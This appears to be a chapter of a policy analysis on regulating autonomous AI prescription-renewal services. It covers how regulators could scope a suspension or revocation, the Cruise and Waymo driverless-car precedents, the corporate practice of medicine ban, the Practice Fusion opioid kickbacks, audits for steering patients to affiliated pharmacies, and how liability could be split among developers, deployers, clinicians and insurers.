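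In March 2004 the DEA immediately suspended the registration of a physician in Richmond, California. It had preliminarily found that large amounts of controlled drugs ordered under her registration were missing, and it had evidence that she had let unregistered people and organisations use the registration to obtain drugs. The suspension cut them all off because they depended on her authority. The same order would do little against an AI service that uses a clinician only as the named prescriber, since the company could put another clinician's name on the next prescription renewal.

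The National Practitioner Data Bank is meant to stop physicians from starting again in another state, but many still do. Levine, Oshel and Wolfe, in *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them*, examined records from 1990 to 2009. Of 10,672 physicians whose clinical privileges had been revoked or restricted, only 45% also had a state licensing action. Oshel and Steinbrook found a slightly larger share in more recent records.

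Others had one licence revoked or sanctioned and kept practising with another. Between 1999 and 2004, nearly 1,000 physicians were disciplined in one state, moved, and were disciplined again for a separate offence, according to an investigator's account published by the Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy. Alerts between boards can help only if someone reports the original problem, and many hospitals kept sanctions under 30 days because they had to report longer ones to the data bank.

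### Deciding what to revoke

A regulator could apply a suspension or revocation to a version of the software, a configuration, a deployment or the whole company. Each option suits a different kind of failure and leaves a different way to get around the order.

| What the order stops | When it fits | How a company could evade it | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | An update introduced the fault | Release a slightly changed version | Cover later versions until the company proves it has fixed the fault |
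| One configuration: a model with its instructions, drug list and data sources | The model is sound but a setting is unsafe | Put the same unsafe rule elsewhere in the software | Ban the behaviour, such as renewing baclofen without a kidney test |
| One deployment: the service in a particular clinic or state | The system fails under local conditions | Offer the same software under another name | Give the software an identifier that it keeps wherever it runs |
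| The whole company | Managers hid evidence or ignored orders | Form a new company or sell the software | Check the history of owners, managers and software |

Suppose an update, version 4.2, makes an AI service miss kidney disease when it renews baclofen. An order covering only version 4.2 would work until the company changed one line of the instructions and released version 4.3. The regulator would then have to prove that 4.3 was unsafe too. A better order would forbid every later version from renewing baclofen until the company had shown, on test patients with kidney disease, that the fault was gone.

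Inspectors also need a way to recognise suspended software that returns under a new name. They could compare cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a program's files. Identical copies have the same hash, so a match would expose a renamed service. But changing a single number in the model produces a different hash. To find a near copy, inspectors could give the new service the cases that the suspended version got wrong and see whether it makes the same mistakes.

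The fault may lie in a base model that several companies use. Suspending one company would then leave the others' patients at risk. Suspending every service built on the model would be too broad if the fault came from one company's own instructions. The regulator could instead warn all the companies, give each a few days to test for the fault, and suspend any that failed or refused.

A company can start again more easily than a physician, who keeps the same identity and training record after losing a licence. Character.AI's planned bankruptcy sale would give a new owner its models without its old debts. The Cicero act requires criminal background checks on major owners, but these would not reveal that an owner's previous company had lost its licence for unsafe prescribing. Licence applications should therefore list the software's origin and the owners' and managers' earlier AI services.

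### Registers and version records

The public register of disciplined models that Bressman's group proposed would be more open than the data bank for clinicians. That data bank's reports are confidential, according to its profile, *National Practitioner Data Bank*. With the public register, a clinic choosing an AI service or a regulator in another state could look up the service's history.

The register would be more useful if every AI prescription carried a number identifying the exact software version that issued it. Pharmacy computers could then reject prescriptions from a suspended version, even if the company ignored the suspension. The Cicero Institute proposes a State Provider Identifier, but that number would identify the licensed company for billing and would stay the same when the company changed its software.

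Companies should also have to report any version they withdraw for safety reasons. Otherwise they could keep a clean record by withdrawing a dangerous version before the regulator acted, much as hospitals avoided reporting to the data bank by keeping suspensions short.

The Cicero act's version logs, called "Clinical Logic Snapshots", would provide some of the evidence for such a register. They would preserve each version's parameters, decision rules and instructions, but not closed models from other companies. If a supplier changed the base model, the snapshots could look identical before and after, even though the service had started making different decisions.

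A supplier that wanted to protect its trade secrets could store old versions of its model itself, give each one a permanent identifier and let investigators run tests on them. That would preserve the evidence without giving a copy of the model to every company that builds on it.

### When 200,000 patients lose a prescriber

One order can stop every copy of an AI service at once. If a faulty version is treating patients across a state, that is a great advantage over retraining or suspending physicians one by one. But every patient who depends on the service loses it at the same moment.

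Something similar nearly happened with human prescribers in June 2024, when the Justice Department announced a fraud case against Done Global, a telehealth company that supplied stimulants for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The same day, CDC's *Disrupted Access to Prescription Stimulant Medications Could Increase Risk of Injury* (2024) warned that patients might lose access to care and face a higher risk of injury and overdose. The agency estimated that disruption could affect as many as 30,000 to 50,000 adults across all 50 states (American Hospital Association, 2024).

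Suppose an AI service renews prescriptions for 200,000 patients every 90 days, and an update causes serious harm in 1 of every 1,000 renewals, beyond the harm that clinicians would cause in the same work. Over the next 90 days, the update would seriously harm 200 patients, and stopping the service would prevent all of that harm.

But suppose 10% of the patients couldn't find another prescriber before their tablets ran out, and 1% of those patients came to serious harm. Treatment would lapse for 20,000 patients, and 200 of them would be seriously harmed, so the suspension would cause as much harm as it prevented.

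In general, stopping the service helps only if the extra harm per renewal is greater than the share of patients who lapse multiplied by the risk of harm from a lapse. In this example the two are equal, because the extra harm is 0.1% and 10% × 1% = 0.1%.

The choice of order changes the result. The table assumes that all 200 harms would occur among 10,000 patients taking one drug, and that standby physicians could cut the lapse rate from 10% to 2%.

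| Response over 90 days | Harms averted | Treatment lapses | Harms from lapses | Net harms averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the whole service | 200 | 20,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Stop it with physicians ready to take over | 200 | 4,000 | 40 | 160 |
| Stop renewals of the affected drug | 200 | 1,000 | 10 | 190 |
| Return to the previous version | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Returning the AI to its previous version looks like the best option, and it is one no board has with a physician. It works only if the company has kept that version, and if that version still runs with current drug information and did not have the same fault. A narrow order also requires investigators to know which drug is involved, and at first they may know only that several patients are in hospital.

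A short suspension of the whole service can give them time to find out which drugs are affected. The regulator could then allow renewals of the other drugs to resume. Only about 15,600 of the 200,000 renewals would fall due in a week, and many of the patients due for one would still have tablets left. More patients would run out as a full suspension went on.

The risk from a lapse also depends on the drug. Missing vitamin D for a month is usually harmless, but suddenly stopping apixaban can increase the risk of a stroke. Doctronic's list includes both. A suspension order should therefore give priority to patients on drugs that are dangerous to stop.

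Keeping physicians on standby is expensive. At five minutes per renewal, 200,000 renewals would take about 16,700 hours, or 90 days of full-time work for about 32 physicians. Regulators could reduce the immediate pressure by letting pharmacists extend existing prescriptions for a few weeks, except for the drug under investigation.

### What a wind-down plan leaves out

The Cicero act requires every company to have an approved plan for closing its service if it becomes insolvent, loses its licence or withdraws from the market. The plan must name a "Successor Data Custodian", such as a state repository, to which the company must transfer all patient data within 72 hours in a format that other systems can read. The company must also set aside enough money to pay for the transfer.

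These records would help a new physician, but the act does not require anyone to take over the prescribing. The plan also does not have to cover a suspension, which could leave patients without the service as suddenly as a revocation would.

If the company fails to carry out its plan, the director can seize its bond. The minimum bond of $50,000 would amount to 25 cents for each of 200,000 patients. The director could demand a larger bond, and probably should for a large service. A stronger plan would name clinicians who had agreed to take over, set aside money for their work and identify the patients they should contact first.

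Insurance must cover later claims for one year longer than state law gives patients to sue for malpractice. In a state with a two-year limit, cover would last three years, but the company could delete the relevant software snapshot after two. The act also requires the company to transfer patient data when it closes, but does not require it to transfer the snapshots. An injured patient might then be able to claim against an insurer but have no way to test the software that made the decision.

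### California suspends Cruise

Driverless cars are the nearest precedent for suspending an autonomous service. In August 2023, Cruise, owned mainly by General Motors, received approval to expand its paid rides in San Francisco. Within days, its cars blocked emergency workers, froze at intersections and collided with a fire truck.

At that time, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a permit. It instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

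On 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Its sensors failed to detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. Cruise's written report to federal regulators left out the dragging. The company gave them the full video that day but never corrected the report, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

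The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service on 24 October 2023, with immediate effect and no set end date. It said that the cars were unsafe for public operation, that the company had misrepresented safety information, and that its testing posed an unreasonable risk (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

The DMV was right to act against the company's permits and not just one version of its software, because a software update could have addressed the failure to detect the pedestrian but could not have made the company's reports reliable. An AI prescribing company that hid patient deaths would deserve the same response.

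The DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver. The equivalent for an AI prescriber would be to stop autonomous renewals but let the service continue with a physician approving each renewal. Patients would be less likely to run out of medicine than if the service stopped entirely, as long as the physicians had time to review the renewals properly.

Cruise never regained its permission to operate without a driver. In November 2024 it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and report on its safety programme each year. Prosecutors could revive the charge if Cruise broke the agreement within three years. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the next month, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. GM blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition, but it had already cut spending after the crash, so the suspension was probably one of several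 reasons.

The suspension prevented further harm by taking all of Cruise's driverless cars off California's public roads with one order. Passengers could take a taxi or a bus instead, but a patient on a blood thinner may have no quick substitute for a prescription renewal service that has been closed.

### Smaller sanctions for cars without drivers

California has since given its regulators more choices. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, hours, speed or operation in bad weather, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It can also require a person in the car. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has fixed the problem.

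For an AI prescriber, similar limits could cover particular drugs, patient groups or numbers of renewals. A regulator could then act on a fault without cutting off every patient.

The new rules also deal with traffic violations by cars that have no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer has been able to issue the manufacturer a notice by leaving it with the car's registration papers or giving it to a company representative. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer reports a danger of injury, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

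A notice carries no set penalty. The DMV investigates and decides what the company must fix, and may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit if the company cannot fix it (The Washington Times, 2026). Another weakness, which the Assembly committee pointed out, is that police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice. The DMV therefore depends on the company to forward notices about its own cars.

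Pharmacists could send similar notices about unsafe AI renewals, but should send them directly to the regulator. The regulator might learn little from one notice, but 20 about the same drug and software version could justify a narrow suspension within days.

### Recall or revocation?

In a recall, a company corrects a faulty product or removes it from use. A software recall may require only an update, so the company can keep operating after installing a safe version. Revocation takes away the company's permission to operate, which it then has to earn back.

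California and federal investigators responded differently after a test car from the driverless-car company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. California quickly revoked the company's permit. Federal investigators traced the crash to a tiny rounding error that had shut down the driving system less than 2.5 seconds earlier, and they accepted Pony.ai's corrected code as a sufficient remedy for the three affected cars. California did not let the company resume driving until late 2022, and then only with a safety driver.

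The recall matched the fault more closely in that case. But a company's repair can also fail, as Waymo's did in 2026. In June, Waymo recalled the software in nearly 4,000 robotaxis after 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). The cars stayed off freeways until they received an update.

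Waymo resumed freeway service later that year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101, and the next day another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways starting 11 November. The company must prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can return (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

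The order barred Waymo from freeways but let it continue on ordinary streets. It applied only in California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in every market, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A less cautious company could have kept running the same software in other states, whereas a federal recall would apply in all of them.

Waymo reports that its cars cause 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that also holds on freeways, the ban could put some passengers at greater risk by moving them into cars driven by people. Regulators of AI prescribers would face the same problem because a service with one dangerous fault may still be safer overall than the clinicians who replace it. That is another reason to restrict only the faulty function when investigators can isolate it.

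A recall should usually come first if the company is honest, understands the fault and can show that its correction works. The regulator should restrict or suspend the service if the fault is still dangerous or returns after a repair, and revoke the company's permission if managers conceal evidence. In the United States, a recall also depends on the FDA treating AI prescribers as medical devices, which it has not yet done for Utah's services. Until it does, a state that discovers a dangerous version can stop it locally but may have to rely on the company to withdraw it elsewhere.

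## Corporate practice bans and the loyalty of AI prescribers

Suspension protects patients once a regulator has found a dangerous fault. It does little to stop a company from favouring profit in its prescribing decisions, for example by renewing drugs that patients no longer need or sending prescriptions to a pharmacy it owns. Few of those patients would suffer enough to complain. Many states try to prevent this problem among human prescribers with the corporate practice ban.

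### Where the ban came from

The ban grew out of American physicians' efforts to organise as a profession. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries they competed with unlicensed healers and with companies that sold medical services for profit. The AMA wrote ethical rules against commercial control and lobbied for laws based on the same principle, according to Boss's *Medical, Inc*. In 1938 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a corporation could not control the judgment of optometrists, and ten years later it extended the rule to physicians.

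California's Supreme Court also ruled on the question in 1938, in a case where a company argued that it merely supplied competent physicians and paid them as contractors rather than employees. The court dismissed the difference between contractors and employees as a "technical distinction" because the physicians' loyalty was divided either way.

The California Attorney General (2026) reviews this history in a brief and cites two reasons for the ban from the office's 1982 opinion. The first is that medical licensing rests on "personal qualification, responsibility and sanction", which do not fit a corporation. Cicero's plan to license companies directly contradicts that reasoning. The second is that a commercial owner divides the professional's loyalties. A physician whose employer profits from each prescription has a reason to write more of them, even if the employer never gives an order.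 The ban is supposed to leave the decision to someone who could lose a licence and can refuse the owner's demands.

Most states have some form of the ban, but they base it on different statutes, court rulings and board guidance. They disagree about when a company's business support becomes control over medicine, according to DLA Piper's *Corporate practice of medicine enforcement* (2026). The ban also has exceptions, such as California's for medical schools, nonprofit community clinics and some health maintenance organisations.

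### The management company workaround

Investors in medicine usually set up two businesses. A physician owns the medical practice and, on paper, controls every clinical decision. The practice employs the clinicians and treats the patients. The investors own a management company, which sells the practice services such as billing, marketing and technology.

The contract between the two businesses can take that control away. The management company may choose a "friendly" physician as the owner and forbid that physician to sell the practice without permission. It may also keep the right to replace the owner at any time, so a physician who resists the company can lose the practice.

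Most telehealth companies, including those that sell weight-loss drugs, use the same structure, according to Dickinson Wright's *Telehealth's Weight-Loss Boom and the Corporate Practice of Medicine*. Drug makers have sued some of them, alleging that executives or managers influenced clinical judgment. The drug makers have a commercial interest in the dispute, since some telehealth companies sell compounded versions of their products.

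### Recent enforcement

California is testing how much control a management company may keep over a medical practice. In *Art Center Holdings v. WCE CA Art*, a private equity firm fired a practice's physician owner, who had refused to fire another doctor, according to the American Medical Association's *Private equity firing wrongly crossed into practicing medicine*. In 2024 a trial court found that the defendants had practised medicine without a licence. Ropes & Gray's *California AG Challenges the Enforceability of Succession Agreements in CPOM Models* (2026) reports that their agreement let them transfer the practice to "a doctor of their choosing".

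On appeal, the attorney general argued that the right to replace the owner breaks the law even if the company never uses it, because the physician knows the company could. The California Medical Association (2026) opposed a blanket prohibition and asked the court to look at the facts of each arrangement. The appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, and the court had apparently not ruled by early December.

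The attorney general has also settled with two companies. Carbon Health, which runs medical clinics, agreed to pay $4.5 million. Its management company had full authority over clinicians' hiring, firing and pay, and made the practices borrow only from it, at above-market interest rates. Aspen Dental agreed to pay $2 million in penalties and $300,000 to consumers. It may no longer hire or evaluate clinical staff, set clinicians' pay or charge dental practices a share of their revenue. Both settlements also covered other complaints, such as misleading advertising or improper billing, so the amounts do not show the cost of breaching the ban alone.

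Oregon passed one of the country's strictest laws on the corporate practice of medicine in June 2025. The law was meant to stop businesses from disguising themselves as physicians' groups, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *PeaceHealth ER case shows that Oregon's new medical law has teeth* (2026). Among other things, it effectively prevents a physician from owning a practice while working for its management company.

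The law's first test came when a hospital in Eugene planned to replace its local emergency physicians with a group tied to ApolloMD, a management company from Georgia. The physicians sued. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the judge asked at a hearing in May 2026 whether ApolloMD's arrangement was "a shell game", and that the hospital gave up the plan and kept the local group before any ruling. The law seems to have helped the physicians, though the publicity may have mattered too.

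Vermont's Act 133, in force since 1 July 2026, bars private equity groups and hedge funds from interfering with clinical judgment or controlling matters like staffing levels and prices. Clinicians harmed by a violation can sue for damages. California's Senate Bill 351, in force since January, applies to the same kinds of investors. An AI company with other owners might fall outside both statutes, although California's older ban on the corporate practice of medicine would still apply to it.

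Elsewhere, enforcement is modest. North Carolina's medical board handles an estimated 30 to 40 cases a year that mainly concern the ban, about 1% of the number of cases it opened in 2025. Its investigators check who keeps a practice's profits, which can reveal that the physician is only a "straw" owner. A bill to tighten the state's rules failed in June 2026, and similar proposals have failed in Maine, Minnesota, New Hampshire and Washington. In September, Democrats in Congress introduced a bill for a national ban modelled on Oregon's law, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley (2026).

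### Does the ban protect patients?

The California brief cites several studies of private equity firms buying health care businesses. One found that nursing home residents' mortality rose by 11%. In another, Medicare patients at acquired hospitals suffered 25.4% more complications such as falls and bloodstream infections than patients at other hospitals. Prices rose by 11% in three specialties, including dermatology. But a review of 55 studies found mixed effects on quality, with more evidence of harm than of improvement.

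These studies measure the effects of private equity ownership, and none tests the ban. A better test would compare prescribing in Oregon before and after its new law, with similar states as a control group.

Investment in California suggests that the ban has not kept investors out. In 2021 private equity and hedge funds invested about $20 billion in health care there and $83 billion nationally. California, with about 12% of the country's population, received 24% of the money despite having one of the better-known bans. The California figure includes businesses that the ban does not cover, so it is only a rough indication.

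Boss thinks the ban on corporate practice may now be "merely symbolic". Jane Zhu, Hayden Rooke-Ley and Erin Fuse Brown drew a similar conclusion in the title of their 2023 article, *A Doctrine in Name Only*, and called for stronger prohibitions.

In *California's Targeting of Private Equity Looks More Like Misplaced Anger*, Hannon (2026), who writes for a free-market think tank, argues that stricter bans could backfire. She considers the evidence against private equity thin and prone to bias. She also argues that management companies help physicians stay out of large hospital systems. Prices at California's largest systems rose 113% in a decade, compared with 70% at other hospitals. If she is right, a stricter ban could replace private equity with hospital systems that have more power over prices. Many of these systems are nonprofits, but they can also gain from higher prices.

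Some critics of the ban want to strengthen it and others want to loosen it, but they broadly agree that physician ownership on paper does not guarantee physician control.

### When the owner writes the software

The management company model depends on keeping business and medicine apart. The practice makes the clinical decisions and the company supplies the technology. But with an autonomous AI prescriber, the technology makes the clinical decisions. The company's staff choose, for every patient, when the system requests a blood test, which of two similar drugs it prescribes by default, and how uncertain a case must be before a physician sees it.

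Monnich (2001), in *Bringing Order to Cybermedicine*, described an earlier form of online prescribing, in which patients filled in a questionnaire and a doctor they had never met decided whether to approve the drug. He wanted states to revive the corporate practice ban to deal with the commercial pressure on such services. The ban could at least protect that doctor's judgment, but the second phase of Doctronic's contract would have no doctor for it to protect.

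A clinician can also resist an owner, as the North Carolina nurse practitioner did when she refused to write a prescription her clinic wanted. An AI model may decline some requests too, but a company that dislikes the result can rewrite the model's instructions or switch models.

A company could try to satisfy the ban by having a physician-owned practice offer the AI service. But if the physician could not inspect the software or block changes to it, the company would still be making the clinical decisions.

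Boss would replace the ownership rule with a test of whether a company influences or dictates clinical decisions. This would catch a management company that controls a practice through a friendly physician who owns it in name only. But every autonomous AI service would fail the test, because someone has to design the software and the design determines its decisions. For AI, a more useful test would be whether the company's financial interests changed what the software decided.

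### Practice Fusion's opioid alerts

Financial interests have already changed clinical software. Practice Fusion, which supplied electronic health records to medical offices, agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. It admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer, later identified as Purdue Pharma, in return for using its software to influence prescribing.

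Purdue paid Practice Fusion nearly $1 million for an alert that prompted physicians to assess patients' pain while treating them, then offered treatment options that included extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion had promoted the deal by predicting that it would increase opioid sales, and Purdue's marketing staff helped design the alert. The alert ran from 2016 to 2019 and appeared about 230 million times.

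The civil settlement covered 13 such arrangements with drug companies. According to the Justice Department, Practice Fusion let sponsors help choose the guidelines behind an alert and the patients who would trigger it. In some cases, sponsors drafted the text.

The corporate practice ban did not prevent this. Practice Fusion did not own the medical practices or employ their physicians, and prosecutors relied on the federal Anti-Kickback Statute. The physicians' independence did not guarantee safety either, because they saw medical advice that looked neutral and could not tell who had paid for it.

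They could still ignore the alert, and many surely did. An autonomous prescriber would remove that protection. Suppose a drug maker paid an AI service to relax its rules for one drug, so that it refused 3% of renewal requests instead of 5%. If the service handled 10,000 requests a month, 200 more patients would receive the drug. Nobody would see an alert, and each renewal would look ordinary.

Kickback law could still apply, especially if Medicare paid for the drug. But investigators would first have to discover the payment. Purdue's alert ran for about three years.

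### What the Cicero act offers instead

The Cicero Institute would waive the corporate practice ban only as far as a company needs to hold an AI provider licence and bill for the service. The company still could not control a human clinician's judgment, so the ban would still protect a physician who supervises a semi-autonomous AI. A fully autonomous service would have no physician supervising individual cases.

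The act replaces the ban with a duty to act "solely in the best clinical interest of the patient". A company breaks this duty if it configures its software to favor its own or its affiliates' finances over a similar, clinically suitable option that is better value for the patient. The duty protects patients better than an ordinary consumer contract does, and it also covers their costs, which a physician may not know when writing a prescription.

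The act bans paid advertising and sponsored results during a clinical encounter. Utah's contract with Nolla, by contrast, allows labelled advertisements.

A company may favour an affiliated pharmacy, specialist or manufacturer only if doing so verifiably benefits the patient. This benefit can be a lower price, faster treatment, better results or greater convenience. The director of the state's licensing division can audit a company's referrals and prescriptions. If the company recommends an affiliate significantly more often than the regional average, it is presumed under the act to have steered patients unlawfully unless it proves otherwise.

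These provisions deal with some conflicts of interest better than others:

| How a company might profit | What the act provides | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a drug maker's advertisement during a consultation | Advertising ban | Changes to the software that the patient never sees |
| Sending patients to its own pharmacy | Steering rule, audits and a presumption of steering | Steering that the company can justify as convenient |
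| Preferring a drug because its maker paid | Duty of loyalty | Payments from a company that does not count as an affiliate, which trigger no presumption |
| Approving renewals it should refuse | Duty of loyalty and the standard of care | High approval rates, which trigger no presumption |

The last row matters most for a renewal service. A service that earns $4 for each approval and nothing for a refusal has a reason to approve doubtful requests, even if it has no affiliates. The act's reimbursement rules favor fixed payments or payment for good results over a fee for each service, which would weaken that incentive. But a fixed payment per patient can reward a company for doing too little, and the act does not set the prices patients pay out of pocket.

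### A steering audit

Suppose an AI service has an affiliated mail-order pharmacy. Across the region, 20% of comparable prescriptions go to that pharmacy. An auditor randomly samples 1,000 of the service's prescriptions and finds that the service recommended the pharmacy for 320 of them, or 32%.

If the service followed the regional average of 20%, the auditor would expect about 200 out of 1,000. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so the number would normally fall between 175 and 225. A result of 320 is far outside that range, so the director could presume steering.

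The company would then have to explain the 120 extra recommendations. If the pharmacy charged $8 for a drug that cost $10 elsewhere, the company could show that it had saved patients money, which would be a good defence. In that case, the audit would have done no harm beyond its cost.

If the pharmacy charged $18 instead, the 120 patients would pay an extra $960 in total, and a service with 10,000 prescriptions a month would cost its patients an extra $9,600 each month. The company could still argue that home delivery was more convenient, because "enhanced convenience through vertical integration" expressly counts as an advantage under the act. A pharmacy built into the same app will nearly always be convenient, so a company could often use this defence.

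The benchmark also matters because the regional average includes the service's own prescriptions. If this service wrote half of the region's prescriptions and everyone else sent 20% of theirs to the pharmacy, its steering would raise the average to 26% and reduce its apparent excess from 12 percentage points to 6. The director can use another benchmark, and should choose one that excludes the company under investigation.

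The act also doesn't define "significantly higher". In a sample of 100,000 prescriptions, chance would not normally explain a rate of 20.3%, though the difference from the average would hardly matter to patients. In a sample of 50, even a rate of 30% could be due to chance. A sensible rule would require a difference that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

Disclosure creates a bigger gap. Under the act, a company satisfies its duty of loyalty if it clearly discloses its financial tie when it recommends an affiliate, even if a human doctor might reasonably have chosen differently. The separate steering rule still appears to require some advantage for the patient. But a company could argue that disclosure is enough, and a patient who needs tablets by Friday may accept the recommendation despite the financial tie.

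A regulator could get a clearer answer by running a test on the software that no one can run on a physician who knows which pharmacy pays. It could run 1,000 simulated patients through the system, swap the ownership labels on two pharmacies while leaving their prices and delivery times unchanged, and run the same patients again. If the recommendations moved with the labels, ownership must have influenced them.

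The test would miss a preference tied to the pharmacy's name instead of its ownership label, so the regulator would need to swap names as well. The regulator would also need the version of the AI that treated the patients. If that version included an outside model that nobody had stored, the company could be at a disadvantage, because it has to use its stored records to rebut the presumption.

### Protection for patients or for physicians?

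Opponents of the ban say that it protects incumbents, and history supports them. The AMA promoted the ban when physicians faced commercial competitors, and in June 2026 it again backed physician ownership and control of medical practices. A physician who owns a clinic also profits from its prescriptions. A rule that keeps a cheap and safe AI service out of the state protects the service's competitors, but it does not protect a patient who cannot get an appointment.

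Physicians have reasons to worry about corporate pressure. *Doctors say they feel pressured to prioritize corporate interests over patients* (Hughes, 2026) reports on a survey with that finding, although a doctors' lobby ran the survey. Supporters also value the ban because it lets regulators act before anyone is injured. A regulator who finds that an investor can replace a clinic's owner at will can act without proving that anyone meant to cause harm. A duty of loyalty, by contrast, usually depends on someone discovering a breach, and fines deter breaches only if discovery is likely.

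Kickback law also limits profit-driven prescribing, and in the Practice Fusion case it reached a company that the corporate practice ban did not. Applying the ban unchanged to AI would probably either prohibit every company-run autonomous prescriber or produce a new set of straw owners. Waiving it in return for the Cicero act's duty of loyalty would rely too heavily on disclosure and after-the-fact audits.

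Stricter rules about money could restore some of the protection. States could ban AI prescribers from taking any payment from drug makers, disclosed or not, and require them to charge the same fee whether they approve or refuse a request, so that the $4 pays for the assessment. Auditors could check both rules from the company's accounts, if the accounts were honest, and nobody would have to prove what a manager intended.

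A physician could also regain some power to refuse. The obvious choice is the medical director whom the Cicero act requires, but the act does not stop a company from replacing a director who objects to a profitable change. The director is therefore in much the same position as the physician-owner in *Art Center*. A state could let the medical director block changes to the clinical rules and require the company to justify any dismissal to the regulator. The company would then no longer have sole control over how the software prescribes, even though the director would not review each prescription.

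## Who should bear each duty

Explaining a decision, compensating an injured patient and stopping the service are separate duties, and they can fall on different parties. For example, a medical director who can block unsafe changes controls part of how an AI service prescribes, but that alone doesn't mean the director should pay when a change injures someone. There are six main candidates for these duties.

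| Candidate | What they control | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model and its updates | Anything from a start-up's savings to a large company's profits |
| Deployer | Which patients and drugs to accept, and which checks to run | Often small without insurance |
| Supervising clinician | The cases that reach the clinician | A personal malpractice policy |
| Company officers | Budgets, staffing and sales targets | Personal wealth |
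| Insurer | The price and conditions of cover | Large, up to the policy limit |
| State that grants the waiver | Whether the service may operate, and on what terms | Large, but usually protected from lawsuits |

One company can fill two of these roles. Doctronic adapts its software for medicine and also offers it to patients, so it is both developer and deployer.

The state is the hardest of the six to hold to account. Utah decided that Doctronic could renew drugs without seeing health records, which may matter more to patients than anything a named prescriber does. But US states are generally immune from lawsuits unless they consent to them, and that consent often excludes licensing decisions, so an injured patient probably can't collect from the state. Utah's contract also requires Doctronic to protect the state against claims. Voters can still punish officials for a bad waiver.

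### Control and the ability to pay

Most proposals rest on one of two principles. The first is that responsibility should belong to whoever has control. Punishing people for something they could not have changed is unfair, and also useless, because they cannot prevent it next time.

The second principle is that responsibility should fall on whoever can pay for the harm and prevent it most cheaply. Lawyers call the party who can prevent harm most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider", an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If a deployer could prevent an injury by adding one question to a form, making it pay for the injury gives it a reason to add the question.

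The two principles often place a duty on the same party, but they conflict when a small company controls the dangerous setting and a large one has the money. Suppose a start-up builds a prescription-renewal service on a large AI laboratory's model and instructs the model to ignore old test results. The start-up controls that instruction, but only the laboratory can pay a large damages award. Making the laboratory pay would help an injured patient, but the laboratory can't inspect every customer's instructions, so it might stop selling to medical start-ups altogether. Refusing to supply uninsured start-ups would be easier for it than inspecting their instructions.

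After the Federation of State Medical Boards published its 2024 guidance, Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA leaned towards the second principle, telling Law360 that responsibility should go to whoever was best placed to mitigate the harm. He objected that the guidance made physicians "solely liable", whereas the AMA wanted "shared liability". His reading is stricter than the text, which called physicians "ultimately responsible" and did not rule out claims against others. But Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen was surprised by how much the guidance emphasised physicians. He suggested that hospital systems should bear some liability if they buy and introduce AI badly, and pointed to developers as well.

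### The AMA's liability brief

The AMA's brief of 29 October 2026 gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA presented this division as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises the argument as saying that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when they do not control so much of the AI's development and deployment.

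*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and finds the vendor 70% at fault and the clinic 30%. If the clinic has promised to indemnify the vendor, it must reimburse the vendor's $700,000 and ends up paying the full $1 million. The contract then undoes the court's decision to divide responsibility according to control.

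A vendor might fairly ask a clinic for an indemnity in case the clinic switches off a safety check. But a blanket indemnity that also covers the vendor's own mistakes gives the vendor less reason to fix them.

In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Under its proposal, AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required a particular product's use.

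The shield depends heavily on the words "as intended". If a vendor's instructions require physicians to verify every output, a physician who misses an error has arguably not followed them. A vendor could therefore weaken the shield by writing stricter instructions, even if physicians don't have time to follow them.

Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The vendor of an autonomous prescriber would find that defence harder to use, since no doctor makes a final decision.

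Each group in this debate wants others to take on more of the work. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems, because hospitals struggle to find flaws in software they can't inspect. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add work regardless of a product's risk. Both have a point about their own limits, but if legislators accepted all of these arguments, nobody would have to monitor how the software performed.

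### Liability that moves with autonomy

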